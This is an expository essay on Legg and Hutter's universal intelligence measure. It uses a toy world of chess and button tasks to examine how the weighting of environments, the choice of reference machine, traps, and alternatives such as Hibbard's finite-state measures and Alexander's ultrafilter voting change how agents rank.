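The values are made up, but they are based on how each agent behaves. The specialist presses buttons at random when it isn't playing chess, so it collects half the money. The table learner picks the right button from its table 90 percent of the time and by luck another 5 percent. The two-step learner loses a little more while it fills its larger table.

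Playing chess perfectly adds less than a trillionth to the specialist's score. If we make chess simpler and change nothing else, the table learner stays ahead until chess has a complexity of only 4 bits, the same as a button task.

Two of the values favour the table learner. In alternation it would earn only about 0.1, since it mostly repeats the same button, and this lowers its score to 0.120. The other value, 0.95, assumes that the money arrives slowly enough for early mistakes to lose almost none of it. This matters because the measure counts rewards from the first step, which is Hibbard's second complaint about it, since we let people learn before we judge them. If round $k$ pays $2^{-k}$ instead, half the money depends on the first guess. An agent that guesses until it finds the paying button, and then presses it 95 percent of the time, has a value of 0.65. With this value in both button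 tasks and nothing from alternation, the table learner would score 0.081, which is still higher than the specialist's 0.070.

With equal weights, the specialist overtakes the table learner, by 0.625 to 0.600, because chess now counts as much as any other task. The two-step learner still beats both. But the specialist's lead depends on which tasks are on the list. Adding two more button tasks, "left pays" and "right pays", with the same values as the first two, lowers the specialist's score to 0.583 and raises the table learner's to 0.717. Adding a few more chess opponents would have the opposite effect. Anyone who uses equal weights therefore has to decide how many versions of each task to include, and that decision can determine the winner. The Solomonoff prior replaces that decision with a formula, although the formula depends on the choice of reference machine.

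### Chess programs outside chess

The toy world assumes that the specialist acts at random outside chess. The real Deep Blue had no behaviour there, since it accepted chess positions and produced chess moves. Legg and Hutter's definition requires an agent to have an action for every history. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (Alexander, Du and colleagues, 2023) stresses that this includes histories that the agent's own choices would never let happen. So before Deep Blue can have a score, somebody has to decide what it does when, for example, it sees a blank screen and two buttons. Many different agents could therefore be called "Deep Blue". They all play identical chess, but almost all of their score comes from behaviour that Deep Blue's designers never considered.

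The choice matters little as long as the agent doesn't respond to rewards. "Up pays" and "down pays" look identical until the first reward arrives. An agent that ignores its rewards presses the same buttons in both, so it misses in one every reward it collects in the other. Its values in the two environments therefore add up to exactly 1, whether it always presses "up", flips coins or follows a more complex routine. The pair contributes 1/16 to its score. It can add at most 1/64, if its default output alternates, plus a negligible amount from chess. No specialist of this kind can therefore score more than about 0.078, which is below even the table learner's pessimistic score of 0.081.

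A specialist that always presses "up" scores 0.0625, less than the 0.070 of an agent that does everything at random and can't play chess. This is partly because the toy world happens to have a task that rewards switching and none that rewards repeating. Legg and Hutter don't say whether Deep Blue would beat the random agent.

### Attaching a learner to the specialist

A designer can easily escape the verdict on Deep Blue by combining its chess program with a table learner and a rule that chooses which one acts. Alexander formally defines "teams" like this, which act as one agent or another depending on what they first observe. In the toy world, a team that plays chess when it sees a chessboard and otherwise uses the table scores $2^{-40}$ more than the table learner alone. The extra code doesn't lower the score, because the score doesn't depend on an agent's size or running time.

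Deep Blue's low ranking therefore doesn't reflect how well it plays chess. A chess champion that can also learn simple tasks outranks a plain table learner, though by a tiny margin. But it is no longer a pure specialist, and nearly all its score comes from its ability to learn simple tasks.

Alexander and colleagues study a mixture that picks one of several agents by lottery at the start and acts as that agent throughout. They prove that its score is the weighted average of the agents' scores. A fair coin toss between the chess specialist and the table learner would therefore score about 0.098, less than the table learner scores alone. A combination can beat both agents only if it uses information about the environment to choose between them.

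Bundling many specialists together does not remove the need for a learner. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) imagine a computer with separate algorithms for shape patterns, number sequences, verbal analogies and the like. It might get a respectable IQ score, yet it would be "next to useless" outside the test. The two button tasks show why adding more algorithms doesn't fix this. A bundle could contain one routine that always presses "up" and another that always presses "down", but the first observation doesn't show which one to use. The bundle has to try one, see whether it is rewarded, and choose accordingly, which makes it a simple learner.

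Even the rule for recognising chess can lower the team's overall score. Suppose 30 of the 40 bits for chess describe the first board the agent sees. Then an environment that shows the same board but rewards only pressing "up" might take about 34 bits, and so might its "down" counterpart. Each would weigh 64 times as much as chess. A team that switches to chess whenever it sees the board would treat both as chess and collect half the reward instead of 95 percent. After weighting, the two losses would total almost 58 times what the team gains from playing chess perfectly. A better team would keep checking whether its chess moves earn any reward, but this is slow because the reward in chess comes only at the end of the game.

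### Generality and usefulness

Deep Blue is still more useful than the table learner to somebody who wants a strong chess opponent, who would get nothing from a program that can find the right one of two buttons. The weights $2^{-K}$ depend on the length of a task's shortest description, not on how often the task comes up or how much anyone cares about the result. A measure of usefulness would have to weight tasks by frequency and importance, which differ from one user to the next.

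Legg and Hutter suggest bringing the score closer to the world we know by measuring an environment's complexity relative to background knowledge, such as Wikipedia. A description then only has to supply what the background leaves out, so a program for chess could refer to the article on chess instead of spelling out the rules. This would increase the weight of chess, perhaps enormously. But picking out one article from several million by its number takes more than 20 bits, and the program would still have to specify an opponent and a schedule of rewards. In the toy world, the specialist overtakes the table learner only if the description of chess shrinks to 4 bits.

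## Which trivial environments an agent must handle

The button tasks decide nearly every comparison in the toy world because they have short descriptions. They also happen to be easy, but that is a separate property, which depends on what an agent has to do to collect the reward. Complexity and difficulty can combine in four ways:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | "Up pays" | Finding the factors of large random numbers |
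| **Complex** | A rich, intricate world that pays the maximum whatever the agent does | A lock that allows one attempt at a random million-bit password |

Only environments in the top left cell are trivial. The rich world in the bottom left comes from Legg and Hutter. An agent there would struggle to predict its next observation, but it doesn't need to, because doing nothing earns as much reward as any other policy.

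A complex environment can also be easy when actions do matter. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) lists a task in which the agent must produce a long, fixed text and sees the correct text after each attempt. A program for this environment must contain the whole text, but the agent only needs the policy "repeat what you have just seen", which fails once and then always works. By contrast, the lock never shows its password, so any policy that reliably opens it must already contain the million bits.

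### Hard tasks with short descriptions

A program for the factoring environment can be short. It picks two random 500-digit primes, shows the agent their product, and checks the agent's answer by multiplying. An environment that shows mathematical statements and rewards proofs is short too, because a program needs only the axioms and the rules of inference to check a proof.

Both tasks have short solutions, so it isn't obvious in what sense they are hard. A factoring policy can try 2, 3, 4 and so on until one divides the number evenly. A proof policy can check all possible texts in order of length and will eventually find a proof of any statement that has one. Hernández-Orallo notes that the simplest policy that does acceptably well in an environment is at most roughly as complex as the environment. Such a policy can consist of the shortest program for the environment and instructions that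 use it to try every possible plan, over longer and longer periods, until some plan's expected reward exceeds a target. A target within a hundredth of the best possible value takes about 7 bits to state, so the policy is only a fixed number of bits longer than the environment's program. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves a similar result for sequences of bits. His predictor counts the bits it has seen, runs the sequence's own program until it prints one more, and predicts that bit.

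If computing time is free, then, every simple environment has a simple solution and the top right cell is empty. Factoring is hard because the short policy takes too long. For a product of two 500-digit primes, trial division needs up to about $10^{500}$ steps. So "easy" has to mean that some short policy does well and also runs fast enough to use. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) discuss a way of counting both, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced. Levin's measure, Kt, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

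$$Kt(x) = \min_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} \{\, l(p) + \log_2 \text{time}(p) \,\}$$

Applied to a policy instead of a string, the same sum charges trial division about 1,660 bits for its running time alone.

The Solomonoff prior uses $K$, which ignores running time, so it also gives large weights to tasks that are short to describe but very hard, such as factoring large numbers. Increasing the number of digits from 1,000 to 1,000,000 adds about 12 bits to the description, which divides the weight by about 4,000, but it raises the number of trial divisions from $10^{500}$ to $10^{500{,}000}$. Faster methods than trial division exist, but the environment can use even larger numbers. The prior therefore favours tasks that are quick to state, and many of these may be beyond any agent that anyone could build.

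Legg and Hutter accept this. They consider a limit on computing resources "either superfluous, or wrong" as part of a definition of intelligence. If such limits are unavoidable, every real agent faces them anyway. If not, it would be odd to call an enormously powerful computer unintelligent because it used too much computation. They add that a rat with human learning and problem-solving abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

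For a practical test, they do suggest replacing $K$ with a measure such as Kt, since people don't usually regard a short program as simple if it runs for an enormous time. But this would penalise the time needed to run an environment, not the time needed to solve it. A factoring environment has to find two primes and multiply them, which takes far fewer steps than factoring their product by trial division. If it takes ten billion steps, Kt adds about 33 bits to the environment's complexity, whereas counting the steps of trial division would add 1,660. The 33 bits would greatly reduce the environment's weight, but an easy environment that took equally long to run would lose just as much.

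Hard tasks such as factoring have little effect on how weak agents rank against each other. The table learner and Deep Blue both score almost nothing on factoring, so it lowers both their scores by about the same amount relative to an agent that can factor.

### Why the weights follow complexity

Legg and Hutter distinguish an environment's complexity from its difficulty, and they weight environments by complexity. This differs from the common view of intelligence as the ability to cope with difficulty, and from exams, which usually give more marks for harder questions. Legg and Hutter agree that a problem is difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. But Occam's razor, as they use it, compares hypotheses about how the whole environment works. A hypothesis can be wrong about most of an environment and still lead to the best actions, if the parts it gets wrong don't affect the reward.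 The razor still ranks that hypothesis by its full length. They therefore argue that the weights must depend on the complexity of environments, not solutions, to reward agents on average for using the razor correctly.

This follows from their aim, but it's a weaker reason than it looks. In the game with the twenty $10 notes, an agent might wonder whether the questioner will recite a random poem from round 13 onwards. The game without the poem is simpler, so by the razor the agent should expect no poem. But the score only counts reward, and the agent should say "Yes" either way, so expecting a poem wouldn't lower its score.

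A more practical problem with weighting by difficulty is that infinitely many environments can share one simple solution. "Always press up" is the best policy in an environment that rewards pressing up, and in every version of it with an irrelevant picture on the screen. If difficulty alone set the weights, all these versions would get the same positive weight and the total would be infinite. Measures based on difficulty therefore need a second rule for dividing the weight among equally difficult tasks.

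### Environments where every agent earns the same

In Legg and Hutter's rich world, every policy earns the maximum reward. In other worlds, every policy earns nothing, or half the maximum. Some environments of this kind are very simple, because a program that ignores the agent's actions needs no instructions for responding to them.

An indifferent environment adds the same amount to every score. The difference between the scores of two agents $\pi$ and $\rho$ is

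$$\Upsilon(\pi) - \Upsilon(\rho) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} \left( V_\mu^\pi - V_\mu^\rho \right),$$

and the bracket is zero wherever both earn the same. One could delete every indifferent environment from the measure without changing the order of any two agents.

Deleting these environments would change the scores, though. Suppose the toy world had a fifth environment, of complexity 2, that always gave every agent full reward. It would add 0.25 to each score, raising the chess specialist from 0.070 to 0.320 and the table learner from 0.127 to 0.377. The gap would still be 0.057, but the table learner's score would be 18 percent higher than the specialist's instead of 81 percent higher. It is therefore a mistake to call one agent "twice as intelligent" as another because its score is twice as high.

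Indifferent environments also show that a low reward isn't always a failure. If an environment never gives any reward, an agent that gets 0 has done as well as possible. The relevant measure is the agent's shortfall, meaning how much less reward it gets than some other agent could. By this standard, every agent handles every indifferent environment. The remaining question is how large a shortfall a high-scoring agent can have in the other trivial environments.

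### How much failure a high score allows

Legg and Hutter say that an agent with a very high score must perform well in "most" simple environments. A short derivation shows why the claim would not hold for all of them.

Suppose agent $\pi$ scores at most $\varepsilon$ less than agent $\rho$. Write $w_\mu$ for the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Then

$$\sum_{\nu} w_\nu \left( V_\nu^\rho - V_\nu^\pi \right) \le \varepsilon.$$

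Now keep one environment $\mu$ on the left and move all the others to the right:

$$w_\mu \left( V_\mu^\rho - V_\mu^\pi \right) \;\le\; \varepsilon + \sum_{\nu \neq \mu} w_\nu \left( V_\nu^\pi - V_\nu^\rho \right).$$

The left side is $\pi$'s weighted shortfall in $\mu$. It can't exceed $\varepsilon$ plus $\pi$'s weighted net gain over $\rho$ everywhere else.

First suppose that $\pi$ has no net gain elsewhere and that $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. In an environment of complexity 4, its shortfall is at most $16 \times 0.001 = 0.016$, so it must do almost as well as $\rho$. In an environment of complexity 40, the limit is about a billion. No shortfall can exceed 1, so $\pi$ can fail completely there.

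If $\pi$ does have gains elsewhere, they can offset failures in simple environments too. Complete failure in an environment of complexity 4 lowers its score by at most 1/16. An equally large gain in one other environment of complexity 4 would offset this loss, as would complete success in 64 environments of complexity 10 where $\rho$ scores zero.

How much an agent can offset a loss in one environment with gains in others depends on how well $\rho$ already does in those others. In the toy world, the two-step learner earns 0.93 in both button tasks and in alternation. An agent that earned the full 1.0 in everything except "up pays" would gain only about 0.0055 over the two-step learner in those other environments, after weighting. So any agent that scores at least as high as the two-step learner overall must earn at least 0.84 in "up pays". The full measure includes far more environments,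 and nobody knows how much an agent could gain in them, so we can't derive a similar minimum for "up pays" there.

Hutter proves a version of this trade-off for the agent with the highest possible score in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. If another agent does worse than this one in only one environment, its gain in any other is at most its loss multiplied by the ratio of the first environment's weight to the second's. With Solomonoff weights, a loss of 0.01 in an environment of complexity 4 could allow a gain of up to 0.64 in one of complexity 10. The same loss in the more complex environment would allow a gain of at most 0.00016 in the simpler one. Hutter's theorem also rules out an agent that does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, but many agents can beat the top-scoring agent in particular environments, including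 simple ones. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AIXI, which has the highest weighted average reward but not the highest reward in every environment.

### Opposite environments

"Up pays" and "down pays" are the simplest example of two tasks that make conflicting demands. An agent can't tell them apart before the first reward, so if $m_1$ is the money available in the first round, its first action earns exactly $m_1$ across the pair. From the second round on, a good learner can collect everything in both. Hence, for any agent,

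$$V_{\text{up}} + V_{\text{down}} \le 2 - m_1.$$

Suppose each of the two tasks offers a reward of 1/1,000 per round for 1,000 rounds. The best possible total across both tasks is 1.999. A learner reaches it by pressing "up" once, staying with "up" if that was rewarded, and otherwise switching for good, so it misses the reward in only one round of one task. An agent that ignores its rewards gets a total of exactly 1. If half the reward in each task is available in the first round, the best possible total falls to 1.5, and one may object that so much shouldn't depend on a lucky guess.

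The lowest possible total for the pair is $m_1$. To get it, an agent must work out which button gives reward and then always press the other one, which takes as much learning as getting the highest total. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that, in general, a very low score is as hard to achieve as a very high one, because replacing each reward $r$ with $1 - r$ turns an agent that minimises reward into one that maximises it. An ignorant agent scores in the middle. For this reason, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) regards a symmetric prior, under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly one half, as a natural choice.

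### Traps

A small change makes the two button tasks incompatible. In "up or nothing", pressing "up" earns reward as before, but the first press of "down" ends reward forever. "Down or nothing" swaps the buttons. Both tasks are still trivial, because the rules are short and an agent that always presses the right button gets all the available reward.

No agent can do well in both "up or nothing" and "down or nothing". If it presses "up" first with probability $p$, its expected reward is at most $p$ in the first and at most $1-p$ in the second, so the total is at most 1. Learning doesn't help, because by the time the agent has learned anything, it has either chosen correctly or lost everything. Hutter's two unmarked doors work the same way.

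AIXI has to choose as well. Suppose the only environments are "up or nothing", with a complexity of 10, and "down or nothing", with a complexity of 11. Pressing "up" first gives a score of 1/1,024, while pressing "down" first gives 1/2,048. The agent with the highest score therefore presses "up" and gets no reward in "down or nothing", a trivial environment that a one-line policy would master.

Traps also penalise careless learning. Even after the table learner finds the right button, its random actions make it press the wrong one about once in 20 rounds. If the money arrives evenly over 1,000 rounds, the learner earns only about 0.01 in each of the two trap tasks, or 0.02 in total. An agent that always presses "up" earns more, with 1 in one task and 0 in the other. In the ordinary pair, the learner wins by about 1.9 to 1.

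The weights determine which pair counts for more. If the trap tasks were exactly as simple as the ordinary ones, the rigid agent would score slightly higher over all four. With one extra bit in the description of each trap task, the table learner would score higher. An extra bit seems likely, since a trap environment has to record whether the agent has ever made a mistake. A more cautious learner, which stays with a button once it has given a reward, gets the highest possible total in both pairs.

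One could also leave traps out of the measure. No single policy can come arbitrarily close to the best average reward in every trap task, however long the agent lives. But Hutter shows that, given a long enough life, a single policy can do this in all environments with a finite number of states where the next state depends only on the current state and the latest action, and where some policy keeps returning to every state. Such environments are called ergodic, and an agent in one can always recover from a bad decision.

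Hutter's proof uses a crude strategy in which an agent that lives for $m$ rounds spends about $m^{2/3}$ of them acting at random and recording what happens, then follows the plan that looks best. The agent experiments for about 100 rounds out of 1,000 (10 percent), or 10,000 out of a million (1 percent). Its average loss per round shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1/3}$, multiplied by a constant that depends on the environment. Hutter also proves that if any policy's average loss per round shrinks to zero in every environment in a class, the same is true of the policy that does best on the weighted average across that class.

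Hernández-Orallo and Dowe think admitting only ergodic environments would be "a strong limitation", because a test of general ability should cover as many kinds of environment as possible. Many real decisions are irreversible, which supports their view. But if the measure includes traps, even a perfect agent will fail some trivial tasks.

### Every simple agent has a simple enemy

Even without traps, every computable agent fails in some environment. The environment that rewards only the action the table learner doesn't favour is one case of a general construction. Legg proves that for every computable predictor, there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. A program for the sequence contains a copy of the predictor, runs it to get the next prediction, and prints the opposite. This program is only a fixed number of bits longer than the predictor. If the predictor chooses at random,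 the program can print whichever bit the predictor is less likely to choose, so the predictor does no better than chance.

Legg extends his results to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will be rewarded. The environment that defeats such an agent contains a copy of it and rewards only the action that the agent is least likely to take. If the agent is short and fast, so is this environment, and so is a policy that succeeds in it by running a copy of the agent and choosing that least likely action. So every short, fast agent fails in some environment that is almost as simple as the agent itself and easy for a different agent.

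An agent can partly avoid this by being more complex. Legg shows that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must have a complexity of roughly $n$ or more. An agent can also do so by being slow. Legg describes a short predictor that, after seeing $n$ bits, runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and bases its prediction on one that matches the history. It eventually learns every sequence whose $n$-th bit takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute. The sequence constructed to defeat it takes longer to compute, so few people would call that sequence easy. But the predictor is useless in practice, because after only 100 bits, a single prediction can take more than $10^{60}$ steps.

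Environments that defeat an agent need not lower its score much. If the shortest environment that defeats the table learner is 100 bits longer than "up pays", it has only about $10^{-30}$ times the weight, so the table learner can fail there completely and still rank above Deep Blue.

### Failing at one button in ten

An agent that does badly in one trivial environment can still be an excellent learner. Suppose there are ten buttons and ten equally weighted tasks, and in each task a different button gives a reward of 1/1,000 per round for 1,000 rounds. A learner that tries the buttons in order and stays with the first one that gives a reward misses between zero and nine rewards per task. Its total across the ten tasks is 9.955 out of 10. An agent that ignores its rewards has an expected total of 1, whether it always presses the same button or chooses at random.

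If a fault prevents the learner from ever pressing button 7, it gets no reward in the task where button 7 gives the reward, although that task is as simple and easy as the other nine. Its total is still 8.964, almost nine times that of the agent that always presses button 7 and does that one task perfectly.

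## How the result changes with another machine or another weighting

The comparisons so far took each task's complexity as given, but it depends on the reference machine. By the invariance theorem, switching machines changes a task's complexity by at most a constant, which is usually good enough for prediction. As Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, the number of errors that a predictor using the Solomonoff prior makes on any computable sequence of bits is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Switching machines therefore changes that limit by at most a constant, which hardly matters once the sequence is long enough.

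Changing the reference machine can shift an environment's complexity by $c$ bits. Because the complexity is in the exponent of the environment's weight, this shift can multiply the weight by $2^c$. A universal intelligence score has no asymptotic limit in which this effect becomes negligible.

### A machine with a chess instruction

In the toy world, chess had a complexity of 40 bits. We can build a new machine on which the one-bit program "1" runs the whole chess environment, including the opponent and the reward schedule. If a program starts with "0", the new machine drops that bit and runs the rest as the old machine would. The new machine is still universal, and every environment other than chess becomes one bit more complex.

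| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of chess | $2^{-40}$ | 1/2 |
| Weight of each button task | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| Weight of alternation | 1/64 | 1/128 |
| **Score of chess specialist** | **0.070** | **0.535** |
| **Score of table learner** | **0.127** | **0.063** |
| **Score of two-step learner** | **0.131** | **0.065** |

The specialist now scores more than eight times as much as the table learner, although neither agent has changed. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proves the general result by constructing, for any chosen environment, a machine that gives it a weight of 1/2 and makes the total weight of all the others arbitrarily small. If 21 zeros replaced the single "0", an agent's score would be within a millionth of half its value in chess.

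A team that plays chess and otherwise uses the table still beats both of its members on the new machine, scoring 0.563. In this small world it does at least as well as they do in every task, so it can't fall behind them under any weighting. The full measure offers no such guarantee, because Leike and Hutter prove that across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. Their proof uses an environment that replays a history up to the point where two agents first act differently, then gives one of them the maximum reward forever and the other nothing. Hibbard's construction can give this environment half the total weight. So for any two deterministic agents that ever act differently while there is still reward to win, one machine puts the first agent ahead and another puts the second ahead.

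### How a hostile machine stops AIXI from exploring

AIXI plans with the same weights, so a bad choice of machine also changes how AIXI acts. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI acts for $m$ rounds and has two actions, "up" and "down". Every program on their machine starts with $m$ extra bits, one per round, which determine whether the two actions are swapped in that round. Swapping them in every round turns an environment that rewards "up" into one that rewards "down". Since all patterns of swaps have equal weight, AIXI expects the same reward whatever it does, and every policy is optimal. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer. The construction also fails if AIXI acts for more than $m$ rounds.

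Their "dogmatic prior" is harder to dismiss. It can be built around any computable policy, such as "always press up". The prior gives a weight of 1/2 to an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of environments until the agent first presses "down", and then never gives reward again. The usual mixture gets a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. As long as AIXI presses "up", both make the same predictions, so nothing it observes can change their relative weights. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the probability AIXI assigns to "down" ending all reward stays at 99 percent.

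Pressing "down" can then be worth at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \approx 0.0099,$$

because only the usual mixture would still pay anything, and it can't pay more than 1. AIXI therefore keeps pressing "up" whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It can settle for a fiftieth of the available reward without ever checking the other button. Leike and Hutter also consider predicting bits for reward. If the dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right, AIXI follows it and does worse than random guessing. An AIXI that cares only about the next reward is immune, since a later punishment doesn't deter it.

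This proof treats the mixture as an environment. Legg and Hutter's measure includes only computable environments, so it excludes the mixture, which isn't computable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adapts the proof to classes that exclude the mixture. It pairs each environment with a more heavily weighted one that behaves identically under the chosen policy and penalizes any departure from it.

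Another option is to change the agent. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, a variant by Tor Lattimore that adds exploration. On any machine, its average shortfall from the best reward still available shrinks to zero. But it has to try actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose a lot of reward, and an agent that falls into a trap can meet the same standard, because little reward is then still available. BayesExp also changes only the agent, so the score depends on the machine as much as before.

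### How high or low a score can go

No agent can score exactly 0 or 1, because some environments always pay the maximum and others never pay anything. Within those limits, Leike and Hutter prove that the choice of machine can do almost anything to a score:

- If AIXI plans with a dogmatic machine and an ordinary machine sets the score, AIXI can come as close as one likes to the lowest possible score.
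- If AIXI plans with an ordinary machine, one can rig the score instead. Find AIXI's first action and give nearly all the weight to an environment that pays nothing after that action and the maximum after any other. AIXI then scores close to 0, and every agent that starts differently scores close to 1.
- For any computable policy, including "do nothing", some machine puts its score as close as one likes to the highest score possible on that machine.

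They also describe a machine that puts 99.9 percent of the weight on one such choice between two first actions. No agent scores between 0.001 and 0.999 on it, and the score shows little more than which action the agent took first.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". Their proofs use machines built to produce absurd results. This shows that universality alone doesn't rule out such results, but it doesn't show that an ordinary programming language would rank a chess specialist above a learner.

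### Restricting the choice to small machines

A natural response is to allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short translators. In the toy world this works well for comparing the chess specialist with the table learner. If the limit is $c$ bits in each direction, the worst case for the table learner makes both button tasks $c$ bits more complex and chess $c$ bits simpler. The table learner still leads at $c = 17$ but falls behind at $c = 18$. The table learner and the two-step learner have close scores, so a one-bit shift can reverse their order. Limiting translator length therefore preserves rankings that rest on large gaps in complexity, but not close ones.

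Limiting translator length doesn't keep out dogmatic machines. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the dogmatic machine for $\varepsilon = 1/1024$ can imitate the ordinary machine with only 10 extra bits. The translator in the other direction mainly has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and $\varepsilon$, and a policy such as "always press up" has a very short description. The limit therefore excludes dogmatic machines with complicated policies more easily than those with simple ones.

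Leike and Hutter object that the restriction only moves the problem, because somebody still has to choose the standard machine. They describe Markus Müller's attempt to avoid this choice. He let universal machines imitate one another at random, with shorter translators more likely, and looked for stable long-run probabilities, but no such probabilities exist.

### Updating the prior on our universe

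Another option is to start with any machine's prior and update it on a long record of observations from our universe. This multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that the environment assigned to the record. If a machine's shortest description of the true laws of physics is 40 bits longer than its description of a rival theory, the two have equal weight once the true laws have assigned the record a probability $2^{40}$ times higher than the rival did. Much of the machine's bias about how the observed world works would therefore disappear, as it does in prediction.

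Bias about untried actions can survive however long the record is. Leike and Hutter's punishing environment loses no weight while the agent obeys. A record in which somebody pressed "down" without harm would refute it, but a hostile machine could instead favour an environment in which the punishments begin the day after the record ends. Specifying that date would take extra bits on an ordinary machine, while a hostile one could have it built in. The record also needs to include rewards, and physical observations alone don't determine what should count as a reward.

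Updating on a detailed record of our universe also changes what the score measures. "Up pays" on its own gives that record almost no probability, so updating effectively removes it. Mostly worlds like ours remain, and button tasks count only in proportion to how often they occur there. The score would then be closer to a measure of usefulness in our world than of performance across all environments. Legg and Hutter's idea of measuring complexity relative to Wikipedia is a milder change because it doesn't remove any environment.

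### Lucky first moves

Another of Hibbard's objections applies even to a reasonable machine. If early rewards carry a lot of weight, a lucky first action in a simple task may count for more than skill in many hard ones.

The toy world shows when this happens. "Up pays" and "down pays" have equal weights there, so good luck in one cancels bad luck in the other. Now suppose the machine makes "down pays" one bit more complex, so that its weight is 1/32 instead of 1/16, and that half the money is available in the first round. Starting with "up" rather than "down" then adds

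$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac1{16} - \tfrac1{32}\right) = \tfrac1{64}$$

to the score. That is as much as perfect performance, instead of complete failure, in 16,384 environments of complexity 20. If the first round offers only a thousandth of the money, the gain falls to 1/32,000. The size of the problem therefore depends on the machine's asymmetries and on the payment schedules.

Hibbard concedes that counting early rewards has some merit, since it favours fast learners. He suggests giving agents more time in more complex environments. Legg and Hutter's reward schedules allow this but don't require it.

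### Do Hibbard's measures exclude simple tasks?

Hibbard argues that favouring short programs makes sense when the programs are answers, but this measure uses programs as questions, and longer ones arguably deserve more weight because they are harder. He therefore proposes finite-state machines as environments. Each is a table listing the next state, observation and reward for every state and action. He sets a minimum and maximum number of states, gives all tables of the same size equal weight, and allows larger sizes to have more total weight. The minimum is meant to stop a few environments from dominating the score.

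The minimum doesn't exclude simple tasks, because a large table can behave like a small one. A table with $n$ states, two actions, one possible observation, and rewards of 0 or 1 has $2n$ entries, each with $2n$ possible values. It behaves as "up pays" if its first state always leads back to itself and rewards only "up". This fixes two entries, so at least one such table in $4n^2$ does this, or one in 40,000 for 100 states. A behaviour that needs all 100 states fixes all 200 entries. Even after counting every way to renumber the states, only about one table in $10^{304}$ produces it.

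Hibbard notes that his model counts different tables with the same behaviour separately, which weights each behaviour by the number of tables that produce it. The calculation shows that this strongly favours simple behaviours, since raising the number of states $n$ reduces the weight of "up pays" only in proportion to $1/n^2$.

He then considers tables in which no state can ever recur. Each round uses a table entry the agent has not used before, and every reward is equally common in that entry across all tables. All agents therefore get the same score, the average of the possible rewards. This weighting removes the advantage of learning simple tasks, along with every other difference between agents' scores. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

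Hibbard's final suggestion is to write environments in an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, and the shorter version he later published recommends such a language as the reference machine. This would rule out the one-bit chess program. The longer version also sets a minimum program length, but one can usually lengthen a short program by adding lines that do nothing. If the measure counts programs rather than behaviours, simple tasks come back this way too.

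### Letting environments vote

Alexander replaces the weighted sum with an election. To compare two agents, each environment in an infinite list votes for the one that earns more reward there. A lead of 10,000 counts the same as a lead of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by pointing out that multiplying all of an environment's rewards by 10,000 produces an equivalent environment.

The difficulty is in deciding which groups of voters form a majority when there are infinitely many. Alexander uses an ultrafilter, a collection of winning groups that obeys four rules:

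- The empty group doesn't win.
- Adding voters to a winning group leaves it winning.
- The voters that two winning groups have in common also form a winning group.
- For every group, either it wins or the group of all other voters does.

A free ultrafilter also has no dictator, meaning that no single voter forms a winning group.

No finite group of voters can win under a free ultrafilter, a lemma whose proof Alexander and Pedersen leave to the reader. Suppose a finite group did win. No member wins alone, so for each member, the group of everyone else wins. By the third rule, the voters shared by the finite group and all these other groups would also win. But no voter belongs to all of them, and the empty group can't win.

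Only finitely many environments lie below any given complexity. If the list contains each environment only once, an agent can fail in every environment of complexity up to a million without affecting the comparison, and it wins if it does better than its rival in all the others. The same is true for any other cut-off. Under Legg and Hutter's method, by contrast, failure in the few simplest environments can decide the comparison.

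Simple skills can still count in such an election. "Up pays" has infinitely many versions with irrelevant pictures. Some free ultrafilters count these versions as a winning group, while others count an infinite set of chess opponents as a winning group. The choice of ultrafilter can therefore decide whether a chess specialist or a learner wins. This choice is harder to examine than the choice of machine, because mathematicians have proved that nobody can give an explicit example of a free ultrafilter.

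The election also treats teams differently from Legg and Hutter's score. Alexander considers a team that waits until its members would act differently, then commits to one of them depending on what it has observed. He proves that in the election such a team always ties with one of its members. Under Legg and Hutter's score, adding a chess program to a deterministic learner can produce an agent that beats both.

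### A score with infinitely small differences

Alexander and Pedersen use an ultrafilter for a narrower purpose. In their "Garden of Eden", an agent gets a reward of 1 at the start and loses it the first time it takes a forbidden action. One agent has a 1 percent chance of taking that action in each round, and another has a 99 percent chance. After 100 rounds, the first still has its reward with a probability of about 37 percent, and the second with a probability of $10^{-200}$. But over infinitely many rounds both are certain to lose it, so both have a value of 0.

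The paradox about intelligence uses a machine on which the Garden has a complexity of 1, its sign-flipped twin has a complexity of 2, and every other environment is exactly as complex as its own twin. For an agent that ignores rewards, every other environment cancels with its twin, so the agent's score is its value in the Garden times $(1/2 - 1/4)$. Both agents therefore score 0, although the first is plainly better for any finite number of rounds.

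Their solution is to keep the whole sequence of scores after 1, 2, 3 and more rounds and treat it as a single "hyperreal" number. Hyperreals include numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. An ultrafilter over rounds determines which of two sequences is larger. After $n$ rounds the two agents score $0.99^n/4$ and $0.01^n/4$, so the first agent now ranks higher.

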